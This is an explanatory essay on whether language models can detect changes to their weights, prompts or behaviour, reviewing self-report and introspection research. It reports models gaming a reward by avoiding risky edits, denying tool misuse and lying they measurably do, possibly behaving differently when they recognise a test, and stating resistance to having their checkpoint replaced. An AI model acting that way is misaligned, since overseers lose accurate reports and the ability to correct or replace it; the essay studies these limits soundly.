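# Can a language model know whether it has changed? Self-reports about weights, drift and training history

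## What can change in a deployed model, and what it could know itself by

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies train one on a very large body of writing, train it further to behave as an assistant, and then deploy it, making it available for conversation through a website, an app or a programming interface. People also ask the model about itself. A statement that a model makes about itself is called a self-report. Developers and safety researchers would like to use self-reports as evidence because they are easy to collect and come in plain language. How good that evidence is depends on where the answers come from.

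If a user asks "Have you changed since last month?", a person would think back and compare, but a language model has no record of last month unless someone supplies one. It can draw on three sources of information. The first is the text in front of it, which includes the question, any instructions or notes from the operator, and whatever it has already written in the chat. The second is its weights, which were fixed by training and encode, among other things, what people had written about language models up to then. The third is the temporary values it computes while producing the reply.

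### How a model produces an answer

A model's weights, or parameters, are the stored numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A large model has many billions of them. A forward pass is one run of the network over its input. It produces the next token (a word or a piece of one), the program adds that token to the text, and the network runs again. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that the network applies the same weights once per token, so a sequence of 11 tokens takes 11 passes.

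Each pass also produces activations, the temporary internal values of the computation. Some of these outlast the pass, because the network caches pairs of vectors for every token and uses them when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 links to earlier positions for the prediction at the 101st token (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), and each link carries 128 numbers. A lot of information therefore carries over from one step of a conversation to the next, but none of it changes the weights.

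θ stands for the model's weights and s for the text so far. The model computes π(a|s), the probability of each possible next token a given s, and θ determines π. A conversation makes s longer. Training is a separate procedure that changes θ. An algorithm scores the model's outputs, calculates which direction to move each weight to improve the score, moves it slightly, and repeats. Fine-tuning is further training on a model that has finished its main training, and a checkpoint is one saved version of θ. For example, the software company Cursor built its programming model, Composer 2.5, by fine-tuning Kimi K2.5, a checkpoint that another company, Moonshot, had released.

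A session is one conversation or task, with the text that the model can see during it. The model answers using only forward passes, with no training steps, so every user of a checkpoint gets the same weights θ. A model could edit its own weights if someone gave it the files and tools, but an ordinary chat doesn't provide that access. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, a Python workspace and graded answers to practice problems. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started again from the original weights, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

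A month of waiting leaves no mark on a model, which matters when it is asked whether it has changed "since last month". *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) points out that an operator can suspend the computation between two tokens, or a conversation between two turns, for any length of time without affecting the output. The model can tell that a month has passed only if somebody has put the date into s. Anthropic does this in its standing instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5, which contain a slot for the current date.

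### A product that retrains on live use

Conversations can still change the weights indirectly, through a later round of training. This usually takes months, but Cursor has shortened it to hours using reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model on scores for what it did. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026, describes the cycle. Cursor serves a checkpoint of Composer to its users, collects billions of tokens of their interactions with it, and converts their reactions into reward signals. It then calculates an adjustment to all the weights and tests the result for regressions. If the tests go well, the new checkpoint goes live. The cycle takes about five hours, so someone who comes back the next morning may be working with different weights under the same product name.

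This mostly did what the company wanted. In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But successive updates also favoured asking a clarifying question over attempting a risky edit, which nobody had intended. This happened because part of the reward depended on the edits the model made to users' code, and the model could not be penalised for code it had not written. Editing rates were falling steeply when the engineers noticed the problem in their monitoring and changed the reward.

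That is a clear instance of drift, a change in a system's behaviour over time, whatever its cause. Suppose someone had asked a checkpoint from the middle of the slide whether it asked users more questions than it had the week before. It would have had its current weights and the text of that session to draw on. Its input did not include the earlier checkpoint, which is the baseline (the earlier or unaltered state against which one judges a change). Even here, a separate training job changed the weights after the conversations, not during them, and produced another checkpoint.

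### The kinds of change

A model's behaviour can change when the operator alters its weights, the arithmetic that runs on them, or the text that the model processes. The last column of the table describes common practice, but operators can do otherwise.

| What changes | Example | Does it alter the weights? | Does anyone normally tell the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A new checkpoint; fine-tuning; an adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights that changes behaviour | Yes, though an adapter leaves the original numbers in place and adds to them | Often a name or version; seldom what the training did |
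| Numerical precision | Quantization: storing weights at lower precision to save memory | It rounds them, without any training | No, unless the operator writes it into the text |
| Serving software and hardware | Another server; a new rule for routing requests | No, unless the rule sends the request to another model | No, with the same exception |
| System prompt and tools | New standing instructions; web search switched on | No | It sees the present version, rarely the previous one |
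| Text within a session | A long chat; a pasted document | No | Yes, the text is in view, though its source may be unclear |
| Stored notes | A memory file about the user | No | It sees the notes it receives, not what someone has deleted |

The system prompt, in the fourth row, is a block of text that the operator places before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's Claude apps put one at the start of every conversation, and the company revises it periodically. These revisions do not apply to customers who use the model through the API. For its current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Two people using the same weights on the same day can therefore see noticeably different behaviour. Safety measures around a model can vary too. According to Anthropic's *System-Prompts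 für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model, but only Claude Fable 5.1 has the additional safeguards.

The machines serving a single conversation may change from one message to the next. Beckmann and Butlin repeat an example from the philosopher David Chalmers in which one pass happens in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California. The model itself doesn't change here. They also discuss systems that switch between a standard model and a reasoning model in mid-conversation, which replaces all the weights at once while the user sees one continuous chat.

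Text in a session can come from parties other than the user and the model. Anthropic may append a reminder to the user's message in a long conversation to keep the model following its instructions. Stored notes also reach the model as added text. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes what passes for learning in today's deployed agents as large collections of text files that software inserts into the context at the right moment. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude's settings show users every remembered item, users can edit or delete any of them, and memory is on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans.

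In nearly every row, then, the model receives at best a description of how things stand now. A new system prompt does not normally include the old one, and providers have at times changed a model's behaviour without announcing it.

### What a self-report can rest on

A model's self-model is whatever in it produces its answers to questions about itself. The term is deliberately loose, because there may not be a single component that produces them all, and different questions may well draw on different mechanisms. The answers can come from three sources, which fail in different ways.

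Testimony is what others have written, either in the training text or in the prompt. Claude Fable 5.1 can give its name correctly because Anthropic has written it into the system prompt. This requires no access to its own workings, and another company's model given the same prompt would presumably give the same answer. Testimony also goes out of date. Willison, a programmer who compares successive versions of Claude's prompt on his blog, notes that the version for Claude 4.6 had to state who the president of the United States was because the model's training data stopped too early. The problem is worse for facts about the model itself, because most of the text a model learns from was written before the model existed.

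A model can also infer things about itself from its own outputs, as an observer would. If a user asks whether the replies in a chat have been getting shorter, the model can reread them and judge. To do this, it must tell its own text from everyone else's. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 25 open-weight models do that by placing the same text in a conversation as the model's own message, a user's message or a system message. Thirteen models represented the text differently internally when it appeared as their own message. Seven could also recognise it as theirs when asked who wrote it. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, claimed a text as its own with probability 0.77 when it appeared as the model's message, and with probability 0.07 or less when it appeared as a user's or system message.

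Every model that recognised its own messages had the internal mark, but six models had the mark and did not use it. When the researchers edited the activations to remove the mark, the models stopped claiming their own messages in all seven configurations tested. Adding the mark to a user's message moved the models towards claiming that message, though by widely varying amounts.

To notice an alteration, a model would need the same two things. The alteration has to leave a trace, meaning a difference in the activations or the output, and the model needs a readout, meaning the ability to turn that trace into a correct statement. The six models carried the mark but could not report it, so finding a trace is not enough to infer a readout.

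In Li and colleagues' experiment, the text in the model's own slot did not have to come from the model. The experiment therefore measured how a model treats the source that the conversation assigns to a text, and a deployed model has no other record to go by. The same problem arises in ordinary use. Anthropic notes in its prompt for Fable 5.1 that users can switch models mid-conversation, so earlier messages that claim to come from a different model may be right. If a model studied "its own" replies in such a chat for signs of change, some of those replies would be another model's.

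The remaining source is introspection, a self-report that depends causally on the internal state it describes. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) use a task that may involve introspection. They give a model a prompt and ask which word will come first, fourth or tenth in its reply, with no reasoning written out beforehand. Ten models got between 38.2% and 60.4% right. The model cannot look the word up in its reply, because the reply does not exist yet. But it might still guess from the prompt, as an outsider could, so a good score alone does not establish privileged access, a way of knowing about oneself that an outsider with the same evidence lacks.

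Naphade and colleagues also draw a distinction that places the user's question rather exactly. Some self-knowledge is a function of behaviour, f(π(a|s), s): what the model would output, given the text s. They call the ability to compute it policy introspection. The wider class, f(θ, π(a|s), s), takes in the weights too, along with the activations and circuits that depend on them, and they call this mechanistic introspection. "Which word will you write fourth?" needs only the former. "Has someone altered your weights?" falls under the latter, which they describe as very limited even in large models. (They left testing it to future work, so this is a judgement and not one of their results.)

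Even perfect mechanistic introspection would not by itself tell a model whether it has changed, because it would reveal only the present θ. The model would also need information about its earlier θ, which would have to come from testimony, a record of old outputs, or something that earlier training happened to leave in the weights.

### What "I" refers to

The discussion so far has taken the meaning of "you" in the user's question for granted. Shanahan lists several things that a language model's "I" could refer to: the abstract model (its architecture and weights), the computing process that runs it, which may serve many users at once, the instance that serves one user, or a single conversation together with its suspended state. He also describes the model as playing characters, by default a helpful assistant.

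One of Shanahan's examples is a model that responds to a correction with "I am still learning, and our interaction will help me to improve". This could come true if the conversation later went into a training set, but not within the chat itself, so "I" has to mean something larger than the chat. In another example, the user says "a few minutes ago you said that you could feel happiness", referring to a different conversation. The model can reasonably deny it, and here "I" means only the current conversation. Shanahan sees no need to settle on one referent, and thinks users and models may switch between referents as the context suggests. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware.

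Slipping between these senses of "I" is usually harmless, but it can turn a true answer to a question about change into a false one. If the operator rewrites the system prompt so that a warm, talkative assistant becomes curt, "I have not changed" is true of the weights but false of the character. If the operator instead ships a new checkpoint carefully trained to preserve the assistant's manner, the sentence is roughly true of the character but false of the weights. And if the session began a minute ago, the running instance did not exist last month and has no earlier state to differ from.

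In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) based an experiment on this ambiguity, using five definitions of "I": the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal, and the stable preferences. Each definition specifies what counts as the same self and what ends it. If the self is the weights, any change to the parameter values produces a different individual, so updates like Cursor's would replace it every few hours. The model family would remain the same self through those updates, because changing one member doesn't end it.

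They then fine-tuned five open-weight models on each definition, using 1,200 short question-and-answer dialogues for each, with any statement of preference, intention or value removed. After training, they told each model about a second deployment, identical to it in every respect, and asked whether that deployment was itself. Fewer than 1% of responses were yes before training. After training, the figure was 70% for models trained on the weights definition, 80% for goal, 83% for preferences and 0% for the running instance.

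The facts about the two deployments were the same each time, but a small fine-tuning run had changed what the model meant by "I". This also affected decisions. Models trained to use "I" for their weights rejected a proposal to replace their checkpoint and delete every copy of the old one 45 percentage points more often than before. These were forced choices in imagined scenarios, and the training used a single random seed, so Hao and Ho have shown what models state, not what they would do. The finding still matters for self-reports about change, because those are statements. Two models could go through the same update and give the user opposite answers about whether they had changed, each consistent with what its training had taught it to call itself. A user who wants to know whether the weights have changed would do better to mention the weights explicitly and to check with the operator.

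## Whether a model's account of its behaviour is about that model

A model would have to know how it behaves now before it could report that its behaviour has changed. Researchers can test this fairly easily by asking a model what it would do in a situation and then putting it in that situation. But a correct prediction doesn't show where the knowledge came from. Most assistants would predict that they apologise when a user corrects them, and most would be right, but anyone familiar with chatbots could make the same prediction about a model they had never used.

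### What privileged access requires

A hungry person knows she is hungry without observing herself, while other people have to rely on how she looks or what she says. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) bases a definition for language models on this asymmetry. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if it can reliably recover the quantity because its internal states encode it, but an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot.

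A true self-report can fail this test, as when a model gives the name in its system prompt. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) discusses a less clear case, the statement "I am bad at three-digit multiplication". If the model's training included a lot of negative feedback on its answers to such problems, another model could draw the same conclusion from that feedback. Otherwise, the statement might rest on something internal.

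Reports of sampling temperature are the best-documented case of a self-report that looks internal but probably isn't. Temperature is a setting in the software that runs a model. The network gives each possible next token *a* a score z_a, and the software picks a token with probability proportional to exp(z_a/T), where T is the temperature. At low T the software nearly always picks the top-scoring token, and at high T it picks unlikely tokens more often. The software divides by T after the forward pass, so the network never receives T as an input, only the tokens that were picked.

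Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini directly about its temperature. It mostly denied having one, and sometimes took the question to be about body temperature. When they had it write a short sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low, it answered correctly. They counted this as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, which requires an accurate report and a causal link from the state to the report. The link exists because the temperature affected the sentence, which affected the answer.

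Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a self-report can be correct, and caused by the state it describes, without relying on privileged access to that state. In their example, someone takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the reading when she wakes. She can correctly report a fever, and her own body caused the report, but anyone in the room could have read the same thermometer. They also had two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at sampling temperatures from 0 to 2, and judge their own temperature each time. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting was.

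In a second experiment, Song and colleagues compared a model's judgement of its own sentence with another model's judgement of it. The model that wrote the sentence had no advantage, but neither model did better than chance, so the comparison was unlikely to reveal one. The first experiment is therefore more informative. Song and colleagues propose a stricter definition of introspection, as a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

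### Predicting a single reply

A test for privileged access must therefore measure whether the model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider does. Binder and colleagues built the test that most later work copies. They show a model a prompt P and ask for a property of the reply it would give, such as its second character, whether the number is even, or whether the choice favours wealth. They ask for a property because a model asked for the reply itself could ignore the framing and just answer P. The model must answer without writing out any reasoning first.

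In one experiment, a model, M1, was fine-tuned on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, with the correct answers taken from its actual replies. A different model, M2, was fine-tuned on the same number of questions about M1's behaviour, and both were tested on datasets that neither had trained on. If both models use only what the training examples contain, M1 should not be consistently better than M2 at predicting M1's behaviour.

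Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own replies more accurately than the other model did. Llama predicted its own replies with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, managed 31.8% on Llama. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself. Although the training examples recorded only each model's most likely answer, the predictions of models trained on their own behaviour also followed how likely the alternatives were, while those of models trained on another model's behaviour hardly did.

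The follow-up experiment comes closest to testing whether a model knows it has changed. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own replies and fine-tuned it on 1,000 replies from another company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On prompts where its replies had changed, its predictions matched its new replies 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7% of the time. Its self-predictions had shifted with its behaviour, although the new training data included no questions about the model itself.

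The altered model predicted its current behaviour, but nobody asked it whether that behaviour differed from before, so this does not show that it knew it had changed. Binder and colleagues suggest that such predictions work by self-simulation. Given "Near the summits of Mount", the network works out internally that it would continue with "Fuji", then reads off the second letter, u. This would not help the model detect a change, because it produces only the current reply and no earlier one to compare it with.

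Self-simulation would also explain the limits of this ability. The trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of their reply. These replies are many tokens long, and a single forward pass probably cannot simulate them. The advantage over outsiders also disappeared when the models had to predict whether they would drop an answer if asked "Are you sure?", which matters more to users. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

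Researchers don't all agree on what to call this ability. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that self-simulation involves privileged access but deny that this is enough for introspection. Classifying the sentiment of a sentence also reads information out of a network's hidden states, and nobody calls that introspection. They would want evidence that the model represents its own representations. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models notice concepts that researchers inject into their activations. Lindsey interprets the self-prediction results similarly, as showing that a model has privileged access to its own learned abstractions, which need not involve any awareness of its own processing.

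Taken literally, the stricter definition from the temperature study would exclude self-simulation. Anyone with access to M1 can give it P and read the reply, which takes about as much computation as asking M1 to predict the reply. Yet Song and colleagues cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged self-access. Binder and colleagues concede that for tasks like theirs, one could simply run the model.

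### A nearly identical model as the outsider

Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data, architecture and much else, so M2 may have done badly because it was very different from M1. A close relative of M1 might have done as well as M1 itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* and design a test around it, using 21 open models, some of which differ only in the random seed that started their training.

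They measured each model's grammatical preferences in two ways. For two sentences S₁ and S₂ that differ in one grammatical detail, the direct measure is log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), which is how much more probable the model makes the first. They also asked each model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and recorded how strongly it preferred each answer. They then correlated model A's stated preferences with model B's direct preferences for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. If models have privileged access to their own preferences, the correlation for self-pairs should be higher than model similarity alone predicts.

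They found no such gain. Similar models agreed more than dissimilar ones, and a model paired with itself agreed no more than its similarity score predicted. Even within a single model, the correlation never exceeded 0.25, although the models answered the grammar questions well by both methods. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result. It included random word sequences, which have no correct answer that could lead all the models to agree.

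Song and colleagues used existing models without training them in self-prediction, and they acknowledge that larger closed models might do better. Their null result therefore doesn't contradict Binder's finding, but it does leave that finding with an uncontrolled variable. Near-copies also matter in practice because a deployed model usually has one, the checkpoint it replaced. A self-report that fits both checkpoints equally well doesn't help tell them apart.

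Later comparisons are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on counterfactual claims about their own behaviour, and in both cases the other model did as well when trained on the same data. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found that Llama and Qwen had no consistent advantage in explaining their own behaviour over explaining each other's, and the explainer's general ability mattered at least as much as whether the behaviour was its own.

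*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite. It measures how much an explanation helps a third model predict the explained model's behaviour. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones. Part of this advantage may come from written reasoning that only the explained model had seen, although the Gemma 3 models, which produce no such reasoning, had an advantage too. But the other models all came from different model families, so the objection about similarity also applies here. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites another positive result, that models need much less data to learn to explain themselves than to explain each other. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

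### Predicting how often

Developers would like to know how often a model gives in to pressure, misuses a tool or lies, especially in situations that are expensive to stage. This is usually more useful to them than knowing the second character of a reply. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests self-knowledge of such behaviour on a larger scale than earlier work. It uses twelve model entries. Six are small to mid-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning.

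Seven of the nine evaluations cover demographic bias in yes-or-no decisions, misuse of tools under pressure, exam accuracy, dropping a correct answer when the user objects, choosing a wrong answer that earns more points, lying under pressure, and scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail or similar acts. The other two use a simulated airline service desk and count forbidden booking changes and handovers to a human. Each evaluation has several conditions, each with a measured rate. In the sycophancy evaluation, for instance, a condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject after the user disagrees.

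The model then predicts its rate for each condition, and Blandfort and Pawar correlate the predictions with the measurements. A score of +1 would mean the predictions follow the measured differences between conditions exactly. A score of 0 would mean they are no guide to those differences, and a model that predicts the same rate for every condition also scores 0. Blandfort and Pawar fixed the settings using one part of the data, then ran the main comparisons once on the rest.

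The important controls change whom the question is about and keep everything else the same. In one, the question is how often "capable AI agents in general" would do this. Another uses the answers that the other models gave about themselves.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
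| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.16 |
| The model on itself, shown its own measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| A separate model (Claude Sonnet 4), shown the same rates | +0.28 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the same items | +0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the same items | +0.35 |
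| Average measured behaviour of the other models | +0.53 |

More information helped the models predict behaviour, but asking them about themselves instead of asking the generic question did not, since the difference between the two scores (+0.24 and +0.28) is within the margin of error. Blandfort and Pawar also scored each model's item-informed answers against every other model's behaviour. The answers scored +0.27 against the behaviour of the model that gave them and +0.25 against that of the others, a self-advantage of +0.02.

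A result like this would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because there would be nothing specific to each model for it to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the individual share of an evaluation as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the others, and c is the best correlation that measurement noise allows. The share is about 0.04 for exam accuracy, since the models mostly find the same subjects hard, and reaches about 0.97 for the airline policy evaluation. But in the airline tasks the model sees only the opening of a long interaction, so it might forecast poorly just because long interactions are hard to forecast.

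The demographic bias evaluation avoids both problems. Its decisions are single ones that the model sees in full, and about three quarters of the measurable variation is specific to individual models. The personal and generic questions both scored +0.26 there. It is also one of two evaluations where the models' own answers added a little to what the other models' behaviour predicted (a partial correlation of +0.15). That could reflect slight self-knowledge, or a reading of the items that the other models didn't share.

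In the development data, models predicted a named model's exam scores more accurately when the name was their own (+0.41, against +0.21 for other names). However, a model's predictions about another model fitted its own scores better than the other model's. Reading the questions seems to have triggered the model's own processing of them, which affected its answer whichever model was named. This is a sort of privileged information and resembles self-simulation, but the model was not using it as information about itself. The advantage for a model's own name also failed to reappear in the final test data.

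If a model's self-descriptions come mostly from a general picture of AI assistants, they should change little when the model does. Suppose a developer's update makes a model give in to users more often. The general picture would stay much the same, so the model would describe itself much as it did before.

### What the word "you" adds

First-person wording had one consistent effect: models rated themselves more favourably. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. The gap fell to 9 points when they were shown the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they gave themselves higher rates than a generic agent. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results and call it descriptive.

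Models seem to answer "How often would you do this?" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", but tend to answer the same question about AI agents with an estimate. In one comparison that changed only the subject of the question, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, against 49% of the answers about AI agents. On the tool-misuse evaluation, every model answered that it would never misuse a tool, but the measured rate of misuse averaged around 40% among the models whose behaviour varied enough to score.

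More explicit questions made this worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average self-reported rate of choosing wrong answers for points was 0.75, but it fell to 0.00 when the question described the behaviour in those terms. A developer who words the question precisely to get a better answer may therefore get a firmer denial.

### Training a model on its own record

If models lack this knowledge, a developer could try to teach it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The records concerned how much more readily a model affirms a behaviour when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no", a tendency that differs a lot between models.

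Fine-tuning a model on a record of its behaviour can change that behaviour, because it changes the weights that produce it. Let M₀ be the original model, and let G(M) be the model that results from fine-tuning M₀ on a record of M's behaviour. The first round gives M₁ = G(M₀), which has learned about M₀'s behaviour but is now answering questions about its own, which may differ. The training fully works only at a fixed point, a model M for which G(M) behaves just as M does, because the record G(M) learned from is then still true of it.

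The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and three targets, along with how far its behaviour moved in a single round.

| Model | Before training: its own behaviour | After training: its new behaviour | After training: the record it learned from | Average movement in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
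| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models learned to predict themselves better. Gemma's and DeepSeek's behaviour barely changed, so the record stayed accurate, and after training their predictions fit the record and their new behaviour almost equally well. Qwen shows the problem most clearly, because its predictions fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say something similar of Llama, whose behaviour changed the most, but the figures show that Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour better than the old record. So the size of the change shows how far a model's behaviour has moved from the record, but doesn't determine which of the two the model will describe.

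Training on this quirk also produced no broad improvement in self-prediction on the nine evaluations. Some of the gain on demographic bias arose because the fine-tuned models behaved more like the other models, which made them easier for anyone to predict. A company that updates its model every few hours, as Cursor does, would have to keep producing new records.

### Rates and the single forward pass

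The self-reports of Binder's altered model tracked its new behaviour without any retraining, but Blandfort and Pawar suggest that rates are harder to report because no single forward pass computes them. When a model processes one situation s, it computes the next-token probabilities π(a|s), and training can connect that information to an answer about itself. A rate is an average of such probabilities over many situations, so on this view training can only teach the model a fact to memorise, such as "for questions of this kind, 83 out of 100".

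One of their experiments supports this. They repeated Binder's training on single replies, and Llama's accuracy at predicting its next reply rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its score for describing its own rates only went from +0.18 to +0.19. Three other models showed the same pattern. Learning to predict single replies evidently did not teach the models how they tend to behave.

But the suggestion doesn't explain the weak results with exact test items. In those tests, the model saw one item at a time and gave a figure for it, and the researchers did the averaging. Each answer needed only information that a single pass should contain, at least where the item included everything relevant, yet the average correlation was only +0.24. Either the models could not simulate their response to the item, or they could but didn't use the result. To help distinguish these explanations, Blandfort and Pawar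 propose having the model write out its response first and then convert it into a prediction, but they have not run that test.

The claim also looks too strong for consistent habits. A model that favours risky options in every context might carry some sign of this in each pass, and models can sometimes name a habit that researchers have fine-tuned into them. The argument is more convincing for uneven behaviour, such as giving in on law questions but not on chemistry, which is what these correlations measure. The direct test would be to train a probe, a small classifier, on a model's activations while it answers, to see whether they encode its rates of behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar present the argument as an interpretation and leave this test for later work.

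### What the frontier result leaves open

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models know themselves better. Binder and colleagues found almost no self-advantage in GPT-3.5 and a clear one in larger models, and Lindsey reports that more capable models are better at detecting injected concepts. Blandfort and Pawar found no such improvement in models' descriptions of their own behaviour. Frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of smaller models (95% interval −0.12 to +0.17).

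That interval makes a large gain unlikely but leaves room for a modest one. The largest advantage that would count as negligible was set at 0.05 before the final test, and the result was too imprecise to rule out a bigger one. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to describe themselves somewhat better (r = +0.48), but with so few models this could easily be chance. Direct self-report averaged about zero on these evaluations, so even an improvement of 0.17 would leave it a weak predictor.

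The comparison uses only four of the nine evaluations, all short text tasks. Several frontier models never misbehaved in some of the longer agentic scenarios, so there were no differences between conditions to predict. The result therefore doesn't cover the settings where developers would most like to rely on self-reports. The models may also have recognised the scenarios as tests and behaved accordingly. If so, "I would not" was a correct prediction for the evaluation, but how they would act outside it is unknown.

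## Whether a model can sense that its processing has been altered

Binder and colleagues altered GPT-4o and found that it could predict its new behaviour, but nobody asked it whether anything had changed. To answer correctly, it would have needed some sign of the alteration itself. The altered weights would produce every word of its answer, but a network does not receive its weights as input, so it has no direct way to read them.

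### Why a model cannot look up its weights

Much of a network's computation consists of multiplying a list of activations x by a block of weights W to get a new list y = Wx. Later layers receive y but not W, and W could not be recovered from x and y. If x and y have 5,000 entries each, one multiplication gives 5,000 equations for the 25 million unknown entries of W, so a vast number of other blocks would have given the same y.

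Training might instead have stored a description of the weights in the weights themselves, but a full copy would not fit. Developers commonly store each weight as 16 bits, so 8 billion weights take up 128 billion bits. Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a model can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight, which is the figure usually quoted. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could memorise about 29 billion bits, less than a quarter of a copy of itself, with no capacity left for anything else. The estimate may not hold for every kind of model, but an uncompressed copy would not fit at any rate below 16 bits per weight.

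Engineers identify files by a checksum, a code of perhaps a few hundred bits computed from the contents. A model could easily memorise a checksum of its own weights, but it would have nothing to compare the code with, because a forward pass does not compute a checksum of the weights it uses. Storing the code would also change the weights, which would then probably no longer match it. Unless somebody gives the model tools to open its own weight files, it can detect an alteration only through the effects on its activations and output.

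### From an alteration to a correct report

Suppose an operator replaces a model's 16-bit weights with 4-bit ones. The change has to leave a trace, and the model needs a readout for it. Two more things have to happen before the model can report the change correctly:

- **Recognition:** the model treats the trace as abnormal, which requires some standard of what is normal.
- **Attribution:** the model names the right cause, in this case lower precision and not, say, a strange prompt.

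A model can complete some of these four steps without the others. It might report an internal quantity accurately without detecting that the quantity has changed, or detect something unusual but identify the wrong cause.

### Injecting a concept

The best evidence that models can sometimes recognise an alteration comes from experiments that temporarily change their activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey made such changes to several of Anthropic's Claude models and asked them whether they noticed.

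To find a pattern of activations for a concept such as bread, he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words. The result is a vector v, a list of numbers that represents what is particular to bread. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and asked whether it detected one. While the model processed the question and wrote its reply, he replaced the activations h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the injection. In control trials, he left h unchanged.

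Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model replied coherently, claimed to detect a thought and named the right concept. The claim also had to come before any mention of the concept. Otherwise a model could write "bread" because of the injection, notice that the word was out of place, and infer the injection from its own text.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, with no false alarms in 100 control trials. Claude Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models did worse. To check whether injection simply makes a model more inclined to answer "yes", Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and it did not answer "yes" more often. The experiments predate Claude Sonnet 4.5 and newer models.

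A "no" from a model with this detection rate is weak evidence that nothing was altered. If half of all trials contain an injection and the model catches 20% of them with no false alarms, 44% of its "no" answers are wrong. A "yes" is more informative if the model never raises false alarms, but 100 clean trials without one cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At a 3% rate, if only one session in 1,000 had been altered, more than 99% of the model's "yes" answers would be false.

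An injection could affect the output without the model detecting it. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections made the replies incoherent. Models also detected some directions more readily than others. Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be much stronger before it reported anything, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

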